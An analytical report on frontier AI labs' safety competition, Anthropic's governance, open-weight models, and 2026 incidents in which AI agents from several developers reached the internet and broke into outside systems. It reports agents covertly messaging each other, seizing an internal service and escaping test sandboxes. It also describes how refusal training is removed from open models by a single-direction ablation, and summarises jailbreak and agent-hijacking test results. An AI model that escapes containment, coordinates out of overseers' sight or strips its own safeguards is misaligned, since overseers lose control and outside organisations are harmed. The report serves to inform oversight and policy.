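OpenAI wants limits that all the labs adopt together. Anthropic's founders instead started from the idea that one careful company could make its rivals more careful by competing with them, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Anthropic has tried this publicly since September 2023, when it published the first safety framework, a policy like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

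### How one company could change the others

Amodei expects other companies to adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. He also thinks rivals have a reason to copy responsible practices, because these practices attract talented people. He believes detailed public analyses of risk help society supervise the whole industry.

Amodei's best example is recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

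In the race models, precautions only slow a developer down. In Amodei's theory, they can also attract recruits and customers. Suppose a safety practice sets a lab back 10 points in lost speed but attracts recruits and customers worth 12. The lab and its rivals all adopt it out of self-interest. None then has an advantage over the others, but a lab that dropped the practice would lose 12 points to gain 10. This works only for practices that recruits and customers can see and care about. Recruits probably see more than customers do, because they talk to the staff and will soon work at the lab.

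Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, which has the most influence over the others, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. He thinks the strategy still works from behind, but less well. According to Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, Anthropic also wanted to stay near the front because it believed that nobody could lead on safety through theory alone, without building advanced models to study.

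### What happened to the safety frameworks

Rivals did follow Anthropic's framework. OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta and xAI followed in February 2025.

Anthropic can't take all the credit for the spread of safety frameworks. The non-profit now called METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had helped develop the idea. The British government asked the labs to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to write frameworks, and Meta and xAI published theirs only after that. Anthropic's example probably mattered most for OpenAI and Google, and it gave governments something concrete to ask for.

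Labs can also copy each other's exceptions. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar clause six months later.

In its original framework, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company dropped this promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It promised instead to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk.

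The argument has some force, but even in Gan's fairly pessimistic model, a large slowdown by one lab noticeably lowers the risk. But Gan assumes that the labs are equally dangerous. If the lab that pauses is the safest one, its pause removes less danger and makes a careless lab more likely to win.

The old promise required Anthropic to stop if it found a dangerous ability, which also gave it a reason not to find one, or to decide that its safeguards were good enough. Replacing the promise removed that incentive, but it also removed the most demanding example that rivals had been asked to follow. Under the new framework, Anthropic promises restraint only when it is ahead, so, like OpenAI's charter, the framework doesn't clearly cover a situation where two labs are level.

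Four months after the revision, Amodei wrote that he was encouraged to see other companies adopt positions Anthropic had advocated for years. He was right about some positions, such as the need for regulation, but Anthropic had moved towards its rivals' position on pausing unilaterally.

### Evaluators, recruits and customers

The practice of embedding outside evaluators spread faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them access like an employee's, whatever its rivals did. Altman posted that OpenAI would do the same, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. OpenAI had its own reason to agree, because it needed to regain trust after its agents had hacked Hugging Face two months earlier. The White House Accord later encouraged similar steps across the industry.

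In thezvi's view, neither lab had fully kept the promise by December. He credits them with letting evaluators in but says they held back some access to protect their intellectual property. Oil companies had raised the same concern about intellectual property when they objected to inspectors from rival firms.

METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei's commitment. They concluded that AI capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably caused around 80 per cent of the speed-up. The software blog Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public therefore learned METR's estimate of how much AI progress had sped up but couldn't check it.

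Recruitment somewhat supports Amodei's theory. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, and Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more to do. But less than a year later, OpenAI was reportedly giving its safety testers only days to check new models, so losing a prominent researcher hadn't brought lasting change there.

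Employees can put pressure on Anthropic too. On 8 September 2026 one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Amodei called for a slowdown four days later, though he attributed his change of mind to faster progress and the Hugging Face attack. thezvi also doubts that candidates' stated reasons are always sincere. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice that had little to do with their decision, and rivals may then overestimate how much the practice matters.

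The evidence that customers reward safety is weaker. Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' use of its services, and therefore its revenue, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Two customers provided almost a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many of the largest can leave at short notice. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to unpopular models and strong competition from OpenAI. Some customers may choose Anthropic for its safety record, but most seem ready to leave for a better product.

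### The trust and the founders' share

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and then had to take him back, worried clients and investors asked Anthropic whether the same could happen there. Its general counsel said it couldn't. Anthropic had created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and were to gain the power to choose most of its directors. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that the trustees' appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026, when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis.

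The trust kept this power when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. It can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus published on 26 October. It has no vote on most other shareholder matters. On those, including the choice of the remaining directors, a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes.

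Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four founders can decide how to use the share, because the founders vote on it among themselves. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute their control, because the number of votes their share carries rises automatically. If ordinary shareholders have 1 billion votes, the founders' share carries about 1.004 billion.

The listing therefore protected Anthropic well against outside investors who might want it to take more risks, but it did less to protect the mission from the founders. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the trust appoints directors and gives advice but doesn't set strategy or run the business. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks the trustees are better suited to general corporate governance than to AI safety. Anthropic's staff and founders could defeat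 the trust with votes, whereas OpenAI's staff defeated the board by threatening to leave.

The directors' independence is also limited in a smaller way. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the board's nominations and governance committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

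The founders' control is meant to end when too few of them remain. If there are fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day countdown begins, after which the company takes back the special share without paying for it. The trust would keep its board majority, and ordinary shareholders would decide the rest.

Until then, a lot depends on what the founders want. They have promised to give 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The pledge could weaken their incentive to cut corners, as the non-profit form does in Glaeser and Shleifer's model. But the founders may still want to make as much money as possible, even if they plan to give most of it away.

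### What Anthropic told investors

Companies usually present safety to the public as good for business. Anthropic did so in its prospectus, describing AI capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing". But it also warned investors that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors and reduce its revenue growth. It added that its public-benefit duties might lead to decisions that hurt its financial performance and share value.

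A warning like this is weak evidence that Anthropic has given anything up for safety. Companies going public list many possible problems, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*), and a company is harder to sue over a risk it has disclosed. What the company says it has already done is better evidence. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic said it had postponed training a new model for more than a month to protect the model from theft, and that such pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its rivals.

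Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, but didn't tell investors how much it spends on it in total. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that in September the company had put safety at about 6 per cent of the computing power used for AI research in a sample week in July. The racing labs in Gan's model use 5 per cent of all their computing power for safety. Anthropic's figure leaves out the computers that serve customers, so safety's share of its total would be lower. Some safety work needs skilled people more than chips, but on this measure Anthropic doesn't stand out from the labs in the model.

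The prospectus also shows how competition can restrict a company whose shareholders can't overrule its founders. thezvi reads Anthropic's core plan as using its AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic has also agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the year to September 2026. The company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and was growing quickly, so a short pause wouldn't bankrupt it, but a long one would be much harder to afford.

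### What the delays cost

Anthropic probably sacrificed more by holding back Claude Mythos than by any other act of restraint. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, which could have helped criminals as well as defenders. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June 2026 and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders could confirm part of this, because Anthropic announced the model in April and limited who could use it. However, an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement.

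Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April, according to Fortune (2026). That was roughly 3 per cent of the 5,300 people it employed by September.

On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining of the next model, the long first stage in which it learns from huge amounts of data, would start in January instead of November. He described the delay of at least six weeks as a precaution and said Anthropic might extend it. Smaller-scale research continued, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026), so Anthropic could use some of the time to prepare a better training run. The first six weeks of the delay would therefore set back its progress by an estimated six weeks at most.

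Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety work during that time. The wait targets *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI.

Two weeks would make little difference to that process. Suppose a lab needs 90 days to build its next model with the help of its latest one, which does research twice as fast as the previous one. During a 14-day wait, the lab can still work at half speed with the previous model, so the project takes 97 days instead of 90. With the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, it would take 120 to 135 days. The shorter wait would still give the safety staff a first look at the model and let Anthropic find out whether such a rule is workable.

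### Delays that outsiders can't check

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can see when training starts. The company also decides which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait, and nobody is known to check those decisions. METR's stay had ended before the postponed training was due to begin.

The delay was probably real. Anthropic disclosed it in the prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble, and Tech Trenches accepts that the company delayed something. The size of the delay is less certain, because a company could plan an early date, miss it for ordinary technical reasons and call the difference caution.

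The lack of verification harms Anthropic's strategy more than it would if the company cared only about its own risks. A secret delay can make one AI model safer, but it can't set an example for rivals or give them the reassurance that pacing depends on in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An evaluator who could inspect the training schedule and publish the dates would solve much of the problem at little cost.

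The other complaint is that Anthropic kept releasing products. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before the listing. Anthropic said it was concerned about future models that could fully automate AI research, for which current safeguards would be inadequate. The releases are consistent with that concern, since selling a finished model is different from training a much stronger one. But sales also pay for that training, and a new model puts pressure on rivals to respond. Reuters described Opus 5.5 as a response to the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

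Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is only weak evidence that investors didn't mind the delay.

Altman also tried to compete on safety. In September he said that OpenAI wouldn't list its shares that year because the safety situation made it an "ill-advised moment to go public". This was an obvious dig at Anthropic, but OpenAI gave up little by waiting, since it had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until 2027.

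### A race in two directions

thezvi's main objection is that Anthropic races to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, in order to lead on safety. Its rivals then copy both its safety practices and its speed. If those practices were good enough to control superintelligence, this might be a reasonable bargain. He thinks they are far from good enough, and he argues that Anthropic could influence the others from second place or a tie.

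Amodei replies that stopping would let authoritarian states build the technology first, and that he believes safe development is possible. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident that development can be safe, or that he would recognise it if he were wrong. In the race models, that kind of confidence gives developers a reason to hurry.

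Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. OpenAI set off the race anyway when it released ChatGPT that November. The public hardly knew that Claude existed, so Anthropic's restraint put no pressure on OpenAI to wait. A company that stayed slightly behind its competitors today could have more influence if it showed outsiders what it was holding back, but it would still have to persuade customers to pay for the second-best model.

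## What open-weight models have changed

Anthropic could keep its first Claude model off the market in 2022 because nobody else had the weights. Some developers give up that control by releasing their models' weights. Supporters of open release think the extra competition and scrutiny make AI more capable and safer.

### The case for releasing weights

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known case for open AI in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* quotes his argument that it should be safer because many people can examine it, as they do with open-source software. He also wanted to stop a few companies from holding all the power. Shibu (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing…*, reports a more commercial motive. Meta had built its services on Apple's closed platform, and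 Zuckerberg didn't want to depend on a rival again.

In August 2026 he returned to the subject in a 14-page essay. According to Reuters, he argued for spreading AI widely instead of leaving it in the hands of a few. Asawa and Gonzalez explain in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that some supporters go further and see concentrated control of AI as the greatest existential risk. The two academics add that a few labs could become single points of failure for every business that relies on them, and cite a 2026 directive in which the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models. A business that has already downloaded a model can't be cut off from it in this way.

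The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI for dangers, accepts much of this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that users can run open models privately and adapt them, and that no provider can change or withdraw them.

Columbia Journalism Review reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton objected to the claim about scrutiny, arguing that people can't inspect an AI model as they inspect ordinary software. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and reading them reveals far less than reading a program or a published cipher.

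Outsiders can test an open model without asking its developer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, downloaded Chinese models and ran them on its own servers. It measured the full abilities of closed American models using versions with some safeguards switched off, which only the developers could provide.

### What Meta did with its own models

A year after his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, which came close to the best models on Epoch AI's capabilities index. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* reports that Meta kept the weights private and cited safety concerns.

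In August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that runs on a computer with one graphics card. It also promised to open the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026).

Meta may have opened the small model first for safety reasons or commercial ones. A company that trails its rivals can win users and undercut the leaders by giving a model away, but a company near the lead would give up potential sales by doing so. In either case, Meta changed its policy when its own judgement changed, much as OpenAI had done.

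Open models can limit the power of the leading labs only if somebody keeps funding new ones. Asawa and Gonzalez doubt that private markets will fund enough of them, because training a frontier model is expensive and the return on giving it away is uncertain.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The usual measure of the gap between open and closed models is how long ago a closed model first matched today's best open model. Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on its index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

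CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from one of China's leading open developers, had a longer lag of about eight months. CAISI scores models and tasks on one scale, where every extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

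DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on, which makes its figure more credible. But Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, point out that three of the nine tests explain most of the gap. Outsiders can't check one of the three because it is private, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on another from a sample of the tasks. CAISI also ran the models in simpler software than programmers use. Lambert thinks the true gap is wider than Brand does.

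AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in October. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the general and hacking abilities of another Chinese model, probably the best open one when it came out in June.

| Source | What it measured | Open model | Lag |
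|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best available | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

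These figures show no clear trend. They do suggest that closed labs are months rather than years ahead of freely available models, so a closed lab's restraint delays the spread of a dangerous ability but probably can't prevent it.

### Who brought prices down

The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. On the tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

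Most of that 45-fold difference comes from comparing a cheap model with a flagship. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a low-priced closed model of similar overall ability that OpenAI had released about a month before V4 Pro. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 per cent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent above. Closed developers can evidently sell older levels of ability cheaply too.

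DeepSeek has still pushed its rivals to cut prices. In May 2024 it launched its V2 model at a very low price, and within about two weeks Alibaba had cut the price of one of its models by 97 per cent and Baidu had made two of its own free. Chips and software can't have improved enough in two weeks to explain these cuts, so they are good evidence of competition, although some companies may have been selling at a loss.

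In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1. Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward and that it had been on the wrong side of history about openness. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

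Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that R1 did hardly any economically valuable work. If they are right, OpenAI reacted before it had lost much business. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can now do much of the coding that brings in Anthropic's revenue.

The effects of competition and technical progress on prices are harder to separate over longer periods. When OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80 per cent in June 2025, it credited more efficient software. Suppose a company charges $10 for a task that costs $4 to run, and better chips and software reduce the cost to $1. If the company keeps its $6 margin, the price falls to $7. If competition also removes the margin, the price falls to $1, so technology explains $3 of the $9 drop and competition explains $6. Labs rarely publish the costs needed for this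 calculation, and competition may also be why they looked for the savings.

Copying lowers prices as well. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, which rivals can use. Open developers can also learn from closed ones through *distillation*, or training a model on another model's output. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails so far behind on hacking. A company that distils a rival's model avoids some of the cost of the original research, much as Celera benefited from the public genome data. If the closed labs slowed down, open models that depend on them would probably improve more slowly too.

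### Why nobody can recall released weights

A closed developer can monitor how people use its model, block dangerous requests with separate software and ban customers who misuse it. None of this works on a copy that somebody runs privately. The main safeguard left is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can undo that training.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a simple way to do this in 13 open models. A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful requests and again for harmless ones, then took the difference. Scaled to a length of 1, this difference gives a direction *r* that is associated with refusing. They removed it from each list *x* by calculating

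*x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*

For example, if *x* is (3, 4) and *r* is (1, 0), removing the part of *x* that lies along *r* leaves (0, 4). The altered models answered most harmful requests and kept nearly all their other abilities. People now share many models with their refusals removed, including on Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

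A developer that discovers a problem after releasing an open-weight model can't retrieve the copies. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and it still circulates widely even though the original download is gone. OpenAI, by contrast, could start withdrawing its flattering ChatGPT update within three days. Users can keep an open-weight model they rely on because the copies can't be recalled, but people can also keep misusing it for the same reason.

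### What developers test before release

When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, its report mentioned no safety tests. The company had published safety tests of R1, an earlier model, in *Nature* that September, eight months after releasing it. The publication *Transformer* acknowledged that DeepSeek may have tested V3.2 without publishing the results, and thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. But unpublished tests give outsiders no reason to trust a model whose weights can't be recalled once people have downloaded them.

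Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, safeguards, or whether attackers could hijack the model when it worked as an agent. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much more about these risks.

Open developers can test for the dangers that matter most after release, but competition hasn't made all of them do so. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 described tests of whether the model helped people plan chemical, biological and computer attacks. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to find out what a criminal might achieve with the weights. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3.

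CAISI's evaluations partly fill the gap. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's refusals. The American models complied with 8 per cent. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work, for example by sending phishing emails in a simulation.

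The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented these results as proof that "American AI dominates". Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report a political "hit piece", and noted that it contained no evidence of spyware and relied partly on private tests. He also complained that CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models, but CAISI had included gpt-oss, which is one. Hartford makes models that don't refuse requests, so he has an interest in the dispute. According to MeriTalk, CAISI called the results preliminary and acknowledged limits in its methods.

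The politics are a reason to distrust CAISI's presentation more than its measurements. Its later reports include results that favour Chinese developers. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was often cheaper than its American counterpart, and that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious hacking questions, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working attacks on software. Resistance to hijacking protects people who use the model as an agent, but it does little against a criminal who can remove the model's refusals.

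### What researchers did with the weights

Some safety research requires a model's weights, the internal numbers that closed labs rarely share. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the weights of open models to find strings of apparent nonsense that made chatbots obey harmful requests. The same strings often worked on OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5, though rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. So research on open models can expose faults in closed ones and give their developers a chance to fix them.

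The work on refusals helped researchers understand how fragile refusal training is, but it also gave everyone a cheap way to undo that training. Tom's Hardware quotes the technology ethicist Catherine Flick, who accepts that removing refusals might help security researchers but thinks the potential for misuse outweighs that benefit.

Asawa and Gonzalez suggest giving trusted researchers secure access to the internals of closed models without releasing the weights. This would preserve some of the research benefit, but only if someone other than the lab chose the researchers and what they could study. It would not help users who want a model that no company can take away.

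### Counting only the added risk

Criminals could write phishing emails and look up poisons before open models existed. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that critics should count only the *marginal risk*, the danger an open model adds to what existing tools allow. They proposed identifying the threat, then estimating how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defences handle it. Those estimates are needed to judge how much risk open models add, how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and how uncertain the answer is. They found that most earlier studies had skipped some of these steps, and that the evidence was too thin to estimate the marginal risk.

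Judging a model by the risk it adds to existing tools is a sensible way to avoid blaming AI for old problems, but the result depends on the baseline. Suppose an attack succeeds 10 per cent of the time with existing tools, and a rule allows any release that adds no more than 3 percentage points. If five successive models each add 2 points to the previous rate, all of them pass, yet the attack now succeeds 20 per cent of the time. A baseline fixed at an earlier date would show the total increase. This approach also resembles OpenAI's policy of adjusting its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model without them. Transformer warns that careless releases give other developers an excuse to release models carelessly too.

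GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which had been publicly available for four months. The open release therefore added little new ability, but it let people use a model this capable without Anthropic's monitoring. A shorter lag between closed and open models is more dangerous because it gives defenders less time to repair their systems.

The added risk has probably grown since 2024. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, and the best American models did much better. After the tests, Moonshot released the model's weights, as TechInformed notes.

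### Who gains from the warnings

Cheap open models threaten the income of the American labs that warn about them. OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned policymakers about powerful Chinese open models, according to a July 2026 Axios report cited by Tom's Hardware. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of the labs' calls for pacing "very suspicious". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute fears that governments will let the companies form a "safety cartel". But Loke and von Thun both think the labs' safety concerns are genuine.

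The labs' motives matter less when someone else has checked their claims. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, warned in July in *Import AI 465* that the gap between controllable models and the "lawless openly diffused frontier" was shrinking (Clark, 2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his evidence came from AISI, which sells no models.

AISI's tests support the warning about hacking, but they don't show that governments should restrict open weights in particular. The labs would gain more from a ban on releasing weights, which would remove their cheapest competitors, than from a rule requiring every developer to test for the same dangers. Companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai could meet that rule without closing their models.

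## Who detected and disclosed the AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several developers got into other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly during tests or training. An AI agent is a model that uses software to carry out long tasks with little human help. The developers included mission-driven labs, ordinary companies and a public institute, so their responses to similar failures can be compared.

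### The incidents

The best-documented case happened in July, when OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. A large group of agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company had itself detected the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but didn't know whose agents were responsible.

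An earlier incident, in June, came to light much later. An OpenAI agent looking up Australian health spending got around the access limits on a government website that holds statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It reached non-public files, but neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had seen patients' records, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*.

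Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. In the most serious case, Claude reached several hundred rows of a real company's data.

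Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests in May, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*. The article also lists Meta among the developers that have admitted such an incident. AISI, the British testing body, had trouble with agents in its own tests in July.

| Developer and type | Date of the event | Who noticed | When the developer told those affected | When the public learned | Who investigated |
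|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (mission-driven, largely closed): Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Both companies, outside security advisers, METR and Redwood Research |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in August | 10 September | 23 September, from the prime minister | OpenAI, Australia's cyber agency and a government task force |
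| Anthropic (mission-driven, largely closed) | April onwards | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic and Irregular, with a METR review planned |
| Meta (profit-seeking, partly open) | August or earlier | — | — | By September | — |
| Google (profit-seeking, largely closed) | May | — | — | September, reportedly after a press report | — |
| AISI (public body) | July | — | — | August | AISI |

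A dash means a detail is missing, not that anyone failed to act. The dates for Meta, Google and AISI are less certain than the others, so the comparison relies mostly on OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report of 26 August that it had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages on a shared internal service, which nobody had intended. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw some of this activity, as well as agents reaching the internet against the rules.

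On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to a hacking test. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded the service, and responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. People inside OpenAI had seen parts of the problem, but the warning didn't reach those who could act on it. Similarly, United never told TWA about a near miss before the 1974 crash.

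On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. On 19 July, an alarm about agents attacking OpenAI's own network led OpenAI to discover that the same agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI might have taken longer to find this out if the agents had not also attacked its network.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. This was true, but the statement left out the earlier warnings. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives soon demanded more details, and OpenAI promised a full report. OpenAI took five weeks to publish it, though the report was frank about the mistakes.

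### How an open model helped the victim

Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and then analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but the work was blocked by their safeguards, which couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

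This is good evidence that open weights can help defenders. GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks, and the same lack of refusals made it useful here. But OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models. Closed developers can therefore offer similar help, provided they approve defenders before an attack begins.

### How one disclosure led to others

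Anthropic began checking its old tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It found all three incidents by the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

OpenAI found the Medicare incident in August during a wider review, which it had started partly because of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic took longer to notice its earliest incident, at least 12 weeks compared with 6 to 11 for OpenAI. But Anthropic told the public within six days of finding out, while OpenAI took at least ten days just to tell the Australian government.

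OpenAI sent that notice to a general email address, according to Kıbrıs Genç TV's *OpenAI Avustralya hükümetinin web sitesini hackledi*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called this unacceptable. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach.

The government was also fairly slow to report the breach. The agency that runs the portal took five days to inform the national cyber security centre, and Albanese told the public eight days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the government.

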